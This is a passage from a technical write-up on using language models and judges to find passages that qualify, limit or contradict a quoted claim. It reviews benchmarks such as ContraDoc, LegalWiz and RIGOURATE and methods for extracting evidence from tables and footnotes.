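In the original experiment, the context was the five sentences before the claim. A long version of sentence 12 could not have included sentence 15 or 310, because both come later. A larger window would fix this.

Followed strictly, the rule that the long version must imply the short one excludes attributions, hedges and corrections, all of which a search for qualifications should find. Neither "The bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries, according to the builder" nor "The bridge can probably carry 40-tonne lorries" implies that the bridge can carry them, and a printed correction to 14 tonnes would contradict the short version. Adding the candidate as a separate sentence, as in the trial example, avoids the rule.

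The test also has only two verdicts, so it can miss a change in confidence. Suppose the doctor concludes that the treatment lowers relapse in the first six months for patients in general. According to the note to Table 3, the figures exclude 60 patients who stopped treatment early. If all 60 were in the treated group and relapsed at the untreated rate of 25%, the treated group would have 45 relapses among 260 patients, and the reduction would be 31% instead of 40%. If 35 of the 60 had relapsed, there would be no reduction.

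The doctor's conclusion probably still holds, so a yes-or-no test would discard the note, even though the note should make the doctor less sure of the conclusion and expect a smaller benefit. A judge can record this change by rating the support for the conclusion before and after reading the note, for instance as "strong", "moderate", "weak" or "none".

The judge may also miss a small omission. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed parts of the evidence for claims and tested whether models noticed that the rest was insufficient. The models were correct 63% of the time when a date modifier was missing, but only 21% when an adverbial modifier was missing. Today's models are much stronger, but a word like "temporarily" is still easy to overlook.

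### Three kinds of overstatement

A verdict is more useful if the judge also explains how the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Zhang and colleagues developed categories for these explanations in *Verifiable by Construction*, their test of fourteen models that attached verbatim quotations to answers about clinical guidelines.

Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first decided whether the quotation made the claim's point at all. If it didn't, the judge recorded an unsupported addition. If it did but the claim went further, the judge recorded one of three types of overstatement. Two other models repeated the judging. The table shows their combined counts for the 7,049 claims that included an exact quotation.

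| How the claim goes beyond the quotation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a point the quotation doesn't make | 2,725 | 2,925 | 3,689 |
| Raises strength ("may consider" becomes "should") | 293 | 196 | 216 |
| Widens scope (a subgroup becomes everyone) | 115 | 166 | 71 |
| Turns an association into a cause | 12 | 17 | 11 |

The main judge classified about 6% of the claims as overstating their quotation and 39% as adding something to it. Additions are probably a little more common than 39%, because the judge recorded only the overstatement when a claim had both faults. The judges differed a good deal on the types. GPT-5 mini labeled more than twice as many cases of widened scope as Grok 4.3. The check against human annotators doesn't settle which judge was right, because it covered only how much of a claim the quotation supported.

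All of these counts come from comparing a claim with its quotation, so they can't show whether the rest of the guideline limits the quotation. The same types can describe such limits if the judge compares the doctor's conclusion with the quotation and the candidate together. Sentence 310 then shows a widened scope, and a sentence saying that patients had chosen whether to take the treatment would show an association presented as a cause.

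The judge has to see the quotation and the candidate together. Sentence 310 alone doesn't contain the conclusion that the treatment lowers relapse, so under the original instructions the judge would record that conclusion as an unsupported addition, just as it would if the candidate were a sentence about recruitment.

### RIGOURATE

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 10,000 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers, then searched the body of each paper for evidence to compare with its claims.

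Eight language models chose the evidence by majority vote. They read the body as numbered sentences, in pieces of under about 1,000 tokens, and returned the numbers of the sentences that supported the claim. The five models that could process images also judged tables and figures. The instructions told the models to exclude paraphrases of the claim.

The models then scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once from the paper alone and again with each of its peer reviews. Adding a review raised the score by only 0.028 on average. To check the scores, two evaluators with PhD-level training rated 30 claims with their evidence. Their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

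James and colleagues also trained smaller models to do both jobs. Training raised the best retrieval model's mean average precision from 45.9% to 54.2%, a measure that is higher when supporting passages rank nearer the top. About 40% of the test passages supported their claim, so a random order would have scored around 40%, and the trained model did only modestly better than chance.

Training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's agreement with the panel's scores from 0.323 to 0.578, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 mini reached 0.493 without this training. These numbers measure how closely a model matches the panel, which may make the same mistakes as the model.

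The main weakness for checking quotations is that the eight models were told to find sentences that *support* the claim. In the trial report, that instruction would not lead them to select sentence 310. They would probably select Table 3 because its columns add up to the 40%, and the older patients' row would come with it. The scoring instructions mention missing limitations, but the selection step may already have removed the sentences that state them. Asking for every passage that supports, limits or conflicts with the claim would be a simple improvement.

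The scores also depend heavily on wording. In a case study, the researchers kept the evidence fixed and reworded one claim several ways. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, and one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. That is reasonable for detecting exaggeration, but sentence 12 misleads the doctor because of what the report says elsewhere, not because its wording is exaggerated.

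### A usable set of labels

Fact-checkers grade omissions by their effect. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses a scale that rates a statement "mostly true" if it is accurate but needs clarification, "half true" if it leaves out important details, and "mostly false" if it ignores critical facts. These grades apply to a whole statement, but a search has to label each candidate separately.

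The labels below indicate whether a candidate changes the claim. The examples use the doctor's conclusion about a 70-year-old over the coming year, except for the fourth row, which uses the conclusion about patients in general.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the quotation | The two can't both be true | "Relapse was equally common in both groups at six months." |
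| Contradicts the conclusion | The quotation may be true, but the conclusion is false | "Treatment raised relapse over the year in every patient over 65." |
| Removes support | The quotation no longer gives good reason to accept the conclusion | Sentence 310 |
| Weakens support | The conclusion still has support, but less of it | The note to Table 3 |
| No adverse effect | The candidate is irrelevant, restates the claim or strengthens the conclusion | "Treatment reduced relapse by 40% and was well tolerated." |
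| Unresolved | The judge needs more text | Sentence 310 without the sentences before it |

An entailment model would often call a candidate open when the judge has labelled it "removes support" or "weakens support". For each candidate with an adverse effect, the judge should also copy the relevant words, give their location and rewrite the conclusion to fit them. For sentence 310, the new conclusion might be "The treatment lowers relapse in patients under 65 for the first six months." If the judge can't name any change the conclusion needs, even to how confidently it is worded, the label is probably wrong.

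### When judges disagree

Existing systems handle conflicting judgements in different ways. Li and colleagues discarded every preview on which their two models disagreed. That gives a benchmark cleaner labels, but in a search it would discard any qualification that one model overlooked. Zhang and colleagues took the majority of three judgements from the same model, and instructed it to choose the verdict less favourable to the claim when it could not decide between two. James and colleagues used majority votes to select evidence but kept every individual overstatement score for training, since people can legitimately disagree about how overstated a claim is.

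Suppose a shortlist has 50 candidates, four of which change the claim. Each judge flags 80% of the candidates that change the claim and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The judges' errors are independent. The table shows the average results of three rules.

| Rule | Kept of the 4 that matter | Kept of the other 46 | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if both judges flag it | 2.6 | 0.5 | 100 |
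| Keep if either judge flags it | 3.8 | 8.7 | 100 |
| Let a third judge decide when two disagree | 3.6 | 1.3 | about 110 |

A third judge is a sensible default. The first two should work separately, and the third should see the candidate in context along with both of their reasons. The program should keep the candidate unless the third judge can explain why it is harmless. When a missed qualification could do serious harm, as it could to the doctor's patient, it is better to keep everything either of the first two judges flags and accept about nine false alarms.

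If the judges agree that a candidate matters but disagree on how much, the program should report the more serious label and show the reasons for both labels. If a candidate is labeled "unresolved", the judges should read more of the surrounding text before anyone votes.

Judges will still disagree about some passages. The instructions in *VeriTrail* (2025) distinguish conflicting evidence from debatable evidence, whose meaning reasonable people could dispute. Adding judges won't settle a debatable passage, so the person relying on the quotation should see it and decide whether it changes the claim.

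Real judges don't make independent errors, especially if they are copies of one model, so the gains from a second or third judge will be smaller than in the table. For example, if every judge compares sentence 310 only with sentence 12 and treats "open" as harmless, all three rules will discard sentence 310.

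## Asking a language model to read the whole document

A judge, however accurate, can't find a sentence that was left off the shortlist. A whole-document scan avoids this problem by having a language model compare every part of the source document with the quoted claim and return whatever limits or denies it. The trial report's 12,500 words fit easily into a current model's input, so the model reads sentence 310 just after the sentences that show which benefit it refers to.

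The model can still overlook something, and you can't tell from its answer that it did. A list containing sentences 15 and 310 looks complete even if it should also include the note to Table 3.

### The prompt

The program numbers every sentence, table row and note in the document. It then adds the quoted claim, the conclusion someone has drawn from it, and instructions along these lines:

> Copy word for word, with its number, every passage that contradicts the claim, limits where or when it holds, attaches a condition to it, makes it less certain, credits it to someone else or corrects it. Include anything that should make a careful reader less confident in the conclusion. Some passages may not mention the claim directly, so you may need to work out the connection. Leave out passages that only repeat or support the claim. There may be none or many. For each passage, explain in one sentence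 what it changes.

If the model returns the exact words and number of each sentence it quotes, a program can confirm that the quotation occurs in the document and find where. The program can also catch copying errors. If the words returned for sentence 310 don't match sentence 310, it can ask the model again.

The prompt lists several kinds of statement because a request for contradictions alone would exclude sentence 310. It includes the conclusion because sentence 12 doesn't mention who stopped treatment, so the note about the 60 excluded patients may seem harmless when compared with that sentence alone.

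The prompt doesn't begin by asking whether the document limits the claim, because a model that answers "no" may not search further. In the tests below, the answer also depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

### ContraDoc

*CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023), an early test of whole-document reading, inserted contradictions into news articles, story summaries and Wikipedia articles of up to 2,200 tokens. GPT-4 picked out statements in each document and wrote a contradiction of each one. A program then added one of the contradictions to the document or replaced the original statement with it. The program kept only versions that still read smoothly according to two automatic measures, and human annotators checked the results.

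The final collection has 449 documents with one inserted contradiction and 442 without. In 271 of the 449, the new sentence replaced the original, so it had to conflict with something else in the document.

Li and colleagues tested four models in several ways. The table gives the results for GPT-4, which did best overall. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the set-up matters.

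| GPT-4's task | Documents used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say only whether the document contradicts itself | All 891 | Said "yes" for 8.0% of the contradictory documents |
| Say whether it does, then quote the evidence | All 891 | Found the altered sentence in 35.6% of the contradictory documents |
| Name the five sentences most likely to show the contradiction | The 449 contradictory ones | Altered sentence among the five in 70.2% |
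| Find the sentence that contradicts a given one | Contradictory ones | Found it in 77.2% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4 scored 70.2% when it was told that the article contained a contradiction and had five guesses to find it. Five sentences picked at random would have included the altered one 16% of the time. In the test where it scored 35.6%, about half the documents had no contradiction, and GPT-4 had to decide whether there was one. Answering "no" for a document that had one counted as a failure, even if GPT-4 could have located the sentence.

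The last test is the closest to checking a quotation, because GPT-4 started from a known sentence. But the paper doesn't give the prompt or say how many answers GPT-4 could offer. It also doesn't say whether the test left out the 73 documents in which both halves of the contradiction are in the same sentence, so that there is no other sentence to find. The difference between 77.2% and 70.2% is therefore a poor measure of how much a known sentence helps. If GPT-4 had only one guess in the last test, the known sentence probably helped by more than seven points.

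The first two tests used the same documents. When GPT-4 could answer only "yes" or "no", it answered "yes" for 8.0% of the contradictory documents. When it also had to quote evidence after a "yes", it answered "yes" for 39%, and 92.7% of those answers quoted the altered sentence. So GPT-4 could locate many contradictions that it missed when asked only for a "yes" or "no".

Llama 2, the weakest of the four models, answered "yes" for 95% of the contradictory documents, but also for nearly all the others, so a high rate of "yes" answers isn't evidence of skill. It quoted the right sentence in only 14.5% of the contradictory documents it flagged.

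### People on the same task

Li and colleagues also gave 150 of the documents to people, one person per document. Half of the documents contained a contradiction. Like GPT-4, the readers had to judge whether each document contained a contradiction and then quote the evidence.

The readers found the altered sentence in 20 of the 75 contradictory documents (26.7%), and GPT-4 found it in 26 (34.7%). The paper concludes that GPT-4 outperforms humans, but a difference of six documents could easily be due to chance. Both did badly, so even a person who reads the whole document can miss a contradiction.

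The annotators who checked the collection had an easier job because they saw the two conflicting sentences highlighted. Checking a quotation is between the two in difficulty, because the checker knows one sentence but still has to find the other.

### Distance between the two statements

In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4, given five guesses, found 89.0% of contradictions between statements more than four sentences apart, 63.2% of those up to four sentences apart, and 50.7% of those within a single sentence. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern at lower rates. The researchers had expected widely separated contradictions to be harder to find. Document length made no clear difference.

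They attribute this to the types of contradiction. GPT-4 found 87.7% of numerical mismatches and 85.1% of negations, but only 61.4% of conflicting opinions and 50.0% of conflicting emotions. The types were unevenly spread, with many more conflicts of emotion in stories than in Wikipedia articles. If the distant contradictions were mostly about numbers and plain facts, they would be easier to find despite the distance.

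That is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare near and distant contradictions of the same type. If each type is equally easy at every distance, that explanation can't be complete, because even the easiest type had a rate below 89.0%. Many documents had more than one type, though, and those may have been easier still.

The result is weak evidence about long reports because the average contradictory document has only 38 sentences. Even a "distant" contradiction is usually a page or two away, whereas sentences 12 and 310 of the trial report are 298 sentences apart.

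### Redact-and-retry

A model may find one problem and stop looking. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, try to prevent this by deleting what the model has found and asking again. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Give the model the document, ask whether it contradicts itself and, if so, ask for the sentences that show it.
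2. If the answer is "no", stop.
3. If the answer is "yes", save the sentences the model quoted and delete them from the document.
4. Ask the same question about the remaining text, and go back to step 2.
5. After a "no", return the very first verdict and all the saved sentences.
6. Optionally, give the saved sentences to the model in one more call and ask which are really inconsistent.

Suppose a program used this method on the trial report but asked for anything that limits the claim. The first reading might return sentence 15. With that sentence removed, the second might return sentence 310, and the third the note to Table 3. The fourth might return nothing, and the search would stop without finding the table's row for older patients.

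Deleting each sentence the model returns shortens the text and keeps the model from returning it again. But it can also remove context needed to understand other sentences. If sentence 311 read, "Nor was it seen in smokers," it would make little sense without sentence 310. Someone checking a quotation could instead keep the full text and list the sentences already found, though Tan and colleagues didn't test that.

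The loop also needs a maximum number of rounds. If the model outputs "yes" but misquotes a sentence so badly that the program can't match it, the program deletes nothing, and the model may repeat the same answer forever. Tan and colleagues reduce this risk by accepting near matches, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the weighted word counts of two sentences.

### Evidence hit, precision and recall

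Tan and colleagues score the sentences a model returns in three ways. Evidence precision and evidence recall are ordinary precision and recall, calculated separately for each document. Evidence hit is stricter than recall because it is 1 only if the model returns every sentence it should, and 0 otherwise.

If a model returned sentences 15 and 310 but missed the other two places that matter to the doctor, its recall would be 50% and its evidence hit would be 0. Returning the entire report would give it a perfect evidence hit and perfect recall, but its precision would be close to zero.

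The averages cover all contradictory documents, and a document that the model wrongly calls consistent scores zero. This gives a useful identity:

hit rate = (share of contradictory documents flagged) × (hit rate among those flagged)

Redact-and-retry can raise only the second factor, because the loop never starts if the model's first answer is "no". On ContraDoc, GPT-4o's first reading flagged 76.3% of the contradictory documents, so retries could not have raised the hit rate above 76.3%.

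The next table shows GPT-4o's results on ContraDoc. The last column gives the average number of sentences the model returned for each contradictory document it flagged.

| Method | Hit rate | Precision | Sentences returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 0.536 | 0.267 | 2.11 |
| Ask several times and pool the evidence | 0.588 | 0.205 | 3.54 |
| Redact-and-retry, no filter | 0.634 | 0.203 | 6.40 |
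| With a filter that may return nothing | 0.548 | 0.261 | 2.85 |
| With a filter that must return a sentence | 0.571 | 0.289 | 2.33 |

With retries, the model found the altered sentence in nearly ten more documents per hundred, but it returned three times as many sentences. The stricter filter removed most of the extra sentences, but it also eliminated more than half of the gain.

The low precision is partly due to the scoring. The model is prompted for "mutually contradictory sentences", which normally means two, but only the altered sentence counts as correct, so a model that returned exactly the right pair would get a precision of 0.5.

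False alarms are a more serious problem. GPT-4o flagged 39.9% of the consistent documents, and without a filter it returned an average of 6.41 sentences for each of them. The filter that must return at least one sentence can't clear a document, and it reduced the average only to 2.26. In 2023, GPT-4 flagged only about 5% of the consistent documents with a nearly identical prompt. Much of GPT-4o's higher hit rate (53.6%, against 35.6% for GPT-4) may therefore come from flagging documents more readily. The two papers also used different rules to match sentences.

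### Two contradictions in one document

A real report can limit a claim in several places, as the trial report does. To test whether models find more than one contradiction, Tan and colleagues joined ContraDoc's contradictory documents in pairs, matching the longest with the shortest. This gave 224 documents, each with two altered sentences. Their average length was 76 sentences. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

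| Method | Both altered sentences found | Evidence recall | Sentences returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 0% | 0.351 | 2.04 |
| Redact-and-retry, no filter | 35.1% | 0.576 | 7.87 |
| With a filter that may return nothing | 10.7% | 0.408 | 3.37 |
| With a filter that must return a sentence | 5.4% | 0.378 | 2.52 |

When asked once, GPT-4o never found both contradictions in a document. It returned about two sentences, which make up one contradictory pair, and didn't mention the other pair. With retries, it found both in 35.1% of the documents, so it failed partly because it stopped too soon.

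The filter then undid most of the improvement. It discarded 34% of the altered sentences that the retries had found, compared with 9% on the original documents. If it had discarded each one independently, both would have survived in about 15% of all documents (0.351 × 0.658²), but both survived in only 5.4%. The filter returned 2.52 sentences on average, so it was probably often keeping one contradictory pair and dropping the other, as the single reading did.

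The filter is also at a disadvantage because it receives only the saved sentences. "This benefit was not seen in older patients" contradicts nothing in a list that leaves out the quoted claim and the surrounding text. Tan and colleagues consider redact-and-retry with the stricter filter the best method overall because it balances finding evidence against returning too much. But eight sentences are few enough that someone who must not miss a qualification can keep them all and have a judge with the claim and the document's context sort through them.

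ContraDoc's documents are already artificial, and the joined ones are a little more so, because each consists of two unrelated articles whose contradictions have no bearing on each other. In the trial report, by contrast, sentence 310 and the older patients' row make the same point, and a model that had found one might leave out the other as redundant. A prompt should therefore ask for repeated qualifications too.

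### When the wording doesn't match

ContraDoc's documents are short, and an altered sentence often shares most of its words with the statement it contradicts. A harder test for a model is finding a relevant sentence in a long text when the question uses different words from the sentence.

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing test called NoLiMa to measure this. They hid a sentence such as "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years" in text from randomly assembled books, then asked which character couldn't eat fish-based meals. In a harder version, they asked who couldn't eat Brandade, so the model also had to know that Brandade is made with fish. The models had to return the answer and the numbers of all the lines it was based on.

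To link sentence 310 to the doctor's patient, the model has to recognize that a 70-year-old is one of the "older patients" the sentence mentions. This is similar to linking a vegan to fish.

The table shows how many of 16 answers were correct at each length. The trial report would have roughly 75,000 characters, so the column for 100,000 is the closest.

| Model and question | 10,000 characters | 100,000 characters | Longest tested |
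|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fish | 16 | 16 | 16 (1 million) |
| GPT-5, Brandade | 14 | 14 | 14 (1 million) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fish | 16 | 16 | 16 (1 million) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Brandade | 11 | 15 | 15 (1 million) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, fish | 16 | 15 | 12 (700,000) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Brandade | 16 | 14 | 8 (700,000) |
| GLM-5.2, fish | 16 | 16 | 7 (1 million) |
| GLM-5.2, Brandade | 8 | 5 | 4 (1 million) |

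The rows also include matching questions about a lactose-intolerant character, milk and cappuccino. All four models were almost perfect on the easier questions at the length of the trial report. At much greater lengths, two stayed perfect and two got considerably worse. Newer models have replaced most of these and would probably do better.

With 16 cases, one answer changes a score by more than six points, so Gemini 3 Flash's low score at the shortest length may be mostly noise. The cases also use only two facts, each worded in two ways and placed at four positions. The results show that a model can make this kind of inference over a long text, but they don't reliably estimate how often it will.

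The difficulty also depends on the surrounding text. Banerjee and colleagues ran a separate test in which the filler was unrelated one-sentence facts, and the model had to combine two facts to answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash got at least 98% right at every length up to a million characters. The trial report is harder to search because many of its sentences are about relapse, age or treatment.

A prompt that asked models to write up to three sentences of reasoning before giving the answer and line numbers improved every model's score on the harder questions, by an average of 12.3 points. That prompt also warned that some details might not be stated directly, so the reasoning may not account for the whole improvement. Both instructions are easy to add, and the prompt at the start of this section includes a version of each.

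### Finding the answer and returning all the evidence

To help someone check a quotation, a model has to report everything relevant it reads. Banerjee and colleagues tested a similar task with 50 questions about news articles. Each question required two to four facts from different articles, and the model received all the relevant articles along with 20 others, about 241,000 characters in total.

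| Model | Correct answer | Cited every required line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 40% |

All three models usually answered correctly but seldom cited all the evidence. With the trial report, a model might similarly answer that the doctor should not rely on the 40% figure and cite sentence 310, but omit that the difference had disappeared by month twelve.

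The second column may understate the models' performance, because news articles repeat facts and a model that cited an equally good sentence elsewhere would have failed. The prompt also asked only for the lines the answer was based on, and a model might need just one of three facts to answer correctly. Still, the results are a reason to distrust a short list of qualifications, even when the model's overall verdict is right.

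In a version of the Brandade test, the text also stated that the dish contains fish, so the answer depended on two lines. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 cited each line at least 95% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 cited the line about the vegan 64.6% of the time and the line about the dish only 21.4%. It may have left out the line about the dish because it had already learned what Brandade is in training. A model could also leave out a qualification that seems obvious. If it has learned to associate older patients with weaker treatment effects, it might take that into account without returning sentence 310.

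Reading everything has an advantage over reading only selected passages. On questions about research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each scored about 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they had all eleven papers than when they had only passages retrieved from them. The test had only 38 answerable questions.

### Where the sentence is

Earlier research, which Banerjee and colleagues summarize, found that models used information in the middle of a long input less well than information near either end. Sentence 310 is about three-fifths of the way through the trial report, so a model would be more likely to miss it if this were still true.

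In one test, the document contradicted common knowledge. A line about a dish stated, for example, that falafel contains minced lamb, and the model had to follow the text. This line was at the start, one third of the way through, two thirds of the way through, or at the end, while a line about a character was always in the exact middle. Contradicting common knowledge lowered the average share of correct answers across models from 76.2% to 69.2%. The loss tended to be larger when the line about the dish was one third or two thirds of the way through.

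Those inner positions are closer to the other line than the start and the end are. The difficulty therefore seems to come from a line being deep inside the text, not from its distance to the other line. This fits ContraDoc, where distance did not visibly worsen results. But it is only a tendency, and Gemini 3 Flash's answers didn't get worse at all when the text contradicted common knowledge.

If a model loses track of the middle of a document, a program can split the document into pieces and have the model read each one with the quoted claim. This is still a whole-document scan, because the model reads every part. The trial report might become five pieces of 100 sentences, with some overlap so that sentence 310 stays with sentences 308 and 309.

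Reading in pieces worked badly on the confidentiality agreements described earlier, where a rule and its exception could end up in different pieces. That is less of a risk here because the model gets the claim with every piece. It could still miss a qualification that depends on two distant passages, such as a clause that applies only to "Representatives" and a definition of that word ten pages earlier. The trial report is probably short enough for a model like GPT-5 to read whole.

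### LegalWiz

Contracts and company policies are longer and more formal than ContraDoc's articles, and their contradictions can be costly. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) had language models write 50 legal documents for an invented aerospace company and insert contradictions, some within one document and others between two.

To create a conflict within a document, a model selected a specific, confident statement. It then wrote a sentence or two contradicting that statement and worked them into the text, ideally some distance from the original. One resulting document says that any unauthorized disclosure of sensitive information counts as a breach starting March 1, but elsewhere says that it won't count as one until May 15.

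Human reviewers noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases. Programs that compared sentences in pairs did much better. One program paired each sentence with the five most similar sentences, and an entailment model labelled the pairs. GPT-4o then judged the pairs that the entailment model labelled contradictory or was uncertain about. When the two models disagreed, the program used the more confident model's answer. On 100 candidate pairs from within single documents, this combination had 89.5% precision and 89.5% recall, compared with 37% precision for the entailment model alone.

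The recall figure is probably too high. The 100 pairs came from the detectors' suggestions and the contradictions that Mantravadi and colleagues had inserted, so an accidental contradiction that no detector suggested wasn't counted as a miss.

### Inserted contradictions and real qualifications

LegalWiz's instructions to the generator excluded much of what a search for qualifications needs to find. LegalWiz asked for a contradiction that was "HARD and DIRECT" and didn't sound like an exception or an explanation, and it banned words including "however", "although", "but", "may", "might" and "sometimes".

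The generator could not have produced sentence 15 of the trial report, because that sentence begins with "Although". It also could not have produced the bridge report's sentence "The estimate rests on one load test and may be too high". Six of the 48 contradictions within single documents concern scope, as when one statement applies globally and another only to one region. Even those had to appear as flat statements, with no sign that the writer knew about the conflict.

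The writer of a real report usually knows when one statement qualifies another. Someone who writes that a benefit "was not seen in older patients" is deliberately limiting an earlier result, and often chooses words that connect the two. That connection makes a qualification easier to find than an inserted contradiction. However, a qualification is harder to find in one respect, because it is compatible with the earlier result and a model looking for a conflict won't flag it.

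ContraDoc has a similar limitation. Its eight types of contradiction include negations, numbers and emotions, but none covers conditions, hedges or attributions. ContraDoc also acknowledges that inserted contradictions don't always resemble the mistakes people make.

The scoring can even penalize a model for finding qualifications. ContraDoc's 442 consistent documents presumably contain plenty of exceptions and hedges, since most news articles do. If a model flagged one of those documents because of an exception, the answer would be marked as a false alarm. If the trial report were in the collection, flagging sentence 310 would be marked wrong. A model or prompt chosen for its ContraDoc score might therefore be worse at the doctor's task than one with a lower score.

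Some test material does come from real documents, such as the Wikipedia articles tagged "self-contradictory" in *WikiContradiction* (2021), which Li and colleagues mention. But that test only requires a system to detect whether an article contradicts itself, not where. The exceptions that Koreeda and Manning found in confidentiality agreements are closer to what is needed, because lawyers wrote them to limit a general rule. A suitable test would take reports like the trial report, choose a sentence from each and a conclusion someone might draw from it, and have several readers mark every passage that changes the conclusion. Building it would be slow, because the readers in Li and colleagues' test missed most of the contradictions, and readers would presumably miss many qualifications too.

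## Tables, footnotes and other distant parts of the document

A language model can only read the text that a conversion program extracts from the file. Sentences 15 and 310 of the trial report are ordinary prose, which usually survives conversion. The older patients' row of Table 3 and the note beneath the table may not survive. Even if they survive, a program has to combine several pieces before comparing them with the quoted claim.

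### Where documents put their limits

Abstracts seldom mention a study's limitations. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, a 2013 survey of 300 biomedical papers, found limitations in the discussion sections of 219 (73%) but in the abstracts of only 16 (5.3%). In 183 (84%) of the 219, the conclusions did not reflect the limitations. A conclusion quoted from one of those papers is therefore likely to be worded as if the limitations didn't exist.

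Patients missing from an analysis are especially hard to notice. *Quality of reporting of trial abstracts needs to be improved* examined 345 trial abstracts from four Chinese medical journals. Of these, 73% gave the number of participants randomized to each group, but only 4% gave the number analysed. A reader needs both numbers to see that anyone is missing. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared the registry entries of 202 trials with the journal articles about them. The analysis of side effects covered every randomized participant in 57% of the registry entries but in only 36% of the articles. Both studies are more than ten years old, so reporting may have improved.

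An abstract can also contradict its own paper. According to one study summarized in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, an average of 13% of abstracts in psychology journals contained something that the article contradicted or didn't mention.

A single publisher may put the same kind of statement in different places. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original. Six of the model cards (pages that describe a model to its users) came from one publisher and offered the same kind of evidence. Three made the claim in prose, two only showed a pair of scores side by side, and one made it only in a table cell. Singh's rules admitted only claims in prose or a table caption, so the audit undercounted such claims.

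A qualification may appear only in a table. The trial report includes both sentence 310 and the older patients' row, but without sentence 310, the row would be the only sign that the treatment might not work in older patients.

Corrections are also hard to match to claims because they may not repeat a claim's key terms. "Correction: the limit on page 4 should read 14 tonnes" shares neither "bridge" nor "40" with the claim it corrects, so a program needs the claim's page number to connect the two. Journals also often publish corrections, and sometimes appendices, as separate files, which someone has to collect before the search begins.

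### From a table row to a sentence

Suppose Table 3 of the report, captioned "Relapses within six months, by age", looks like this. The heading "Relapses / patients" spans two columns.

| Age | Relapses / patients | |
|---|---|---|
| | Treatedᵃ | Untreated |
| Under 65 | 12/120 | 32/120 |
| 65 or over | 18/80 | 18/80 |

The note reads, "ᵃ Excludes 60 patients who stopped treatment in the first month."

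Nothing in the table states that the treatment failed in older patients. A reader has to compare 18 of 80 with 18 of 80. A program can do the same in five steps:

1. **Recover the grid.** The program works out which text belongs to which cell and which cells span several rows or columns. *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) describes a cell with four numbers, (i, j, r, c). The cell starts at row i and column j and extends over r more rows and c more columns. "Relapses / patients" is (1, 2, 0, 1).
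2. **Attach the headings.** The last cell in the bottom row gets "65 or over", "Relapses / patients" and "Untreated".
3. **Attach the notes.** The marker is on "Treated", so the note applies to that whole column. This confirms that all 60 patients were in the treated group, which the note's wording doesn't state.
4. **Write the row as a sentence.** "Among patients aged 65 or over, 18 of 80 treated and 18 of 80 untreated patients relapsed within six months. The treated figures exclude 60 patients, of unstated age, who stopped treatment in the first month."
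5. **Compare it with the claim.** Both rates are 22.5%, so the reduction is zero, not 40%.

The words "of unstated age" matter in step 4 because if the program pasted the note into the row unchanged, a judge could think that all 60 were over 65.

The program should also label the sentence as its own wording. One of the 17 quotations that Singh initially recorded did not appear in its source, because a person or program had rewritten a table cell as prose.

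Once the row is written as a sentence, it shares the word "relapse" with sentence 12. This raises the row's word weight from zero to 2.3, the same as sentence 15's.

Böschen (2026), in *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser*, describes a program that works similarly but is meant for collecting statistical results. It can write out a table row by row, column by column or cell by cell. Row by row works best for Table 3 because it keeps the two 18/80 figures together. Cell by cell would put them in separate sentences, and neither is informative alone.

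Böschen's program also replaces markers with the text of their notes. It can interpret a missing marker, too. If a table puts an asterisk on every statistically significant result, a result without one wasn't significant, and that may be the only sign that a treatment didn't clearly work in some group of patients. Böschen leaves this feature off by default because it is often wrong.

For step 5, *SciLens* (2026) prompts a language model to split a claim into parts that can be checked against a table and to link each part to a row, column, value, unit or calculation. The doctor's conclusion would have at least three parts: the patient is 70, relapse becomes less likely, and the benefit lasts a year. The row for older patients doesn't support the second part. According to the caption, the table covers only six months, so it can't confirm the third part either.

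### What the note does to the claim

The report doesn't give the number of relapses among the 60 excluded patients. If none of them relapsed, relapse was 54% lower among the treated than among the untreated, and if all did, it was 38% *higher*. Neither extreme is likely, but the report has no data that would narrow the range.

The note also qualifies the older patients' row. Suppose 20 of the 60 were 65 or over and none of those 20 relapsed. Then 18% of the 100 older treated patients relapsed, compared with 22.5% of the untreated, a relative reduction of 20%. A program that returns the row should return the note with it, or the doctor may be too confident that the treatment does nothing for a 70-year-old.

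### Where the steps fail

PDF files cause many of the failures, because a PDF typically records where each character goes on the page but not which characters form a table. The library that Böschen's program uses for PDFs can't extract captions or notes. It made mistakes on an example with merged headings, and it treats a table that continues on another page as two tables. If a page break fell before the last row of Table 3, the older patients' figures would end up in a table with no headings.

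Several other faults would change what a judge reads in Table 3.

| Fault | Result | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| A note marker runs into a number | "18/80¹" becomes "18/801" | Relapse looks 90% lower in older treated patients |
| The marker disappears | The note no longer points to a column | Nobody can be sure which group the 60 were in |
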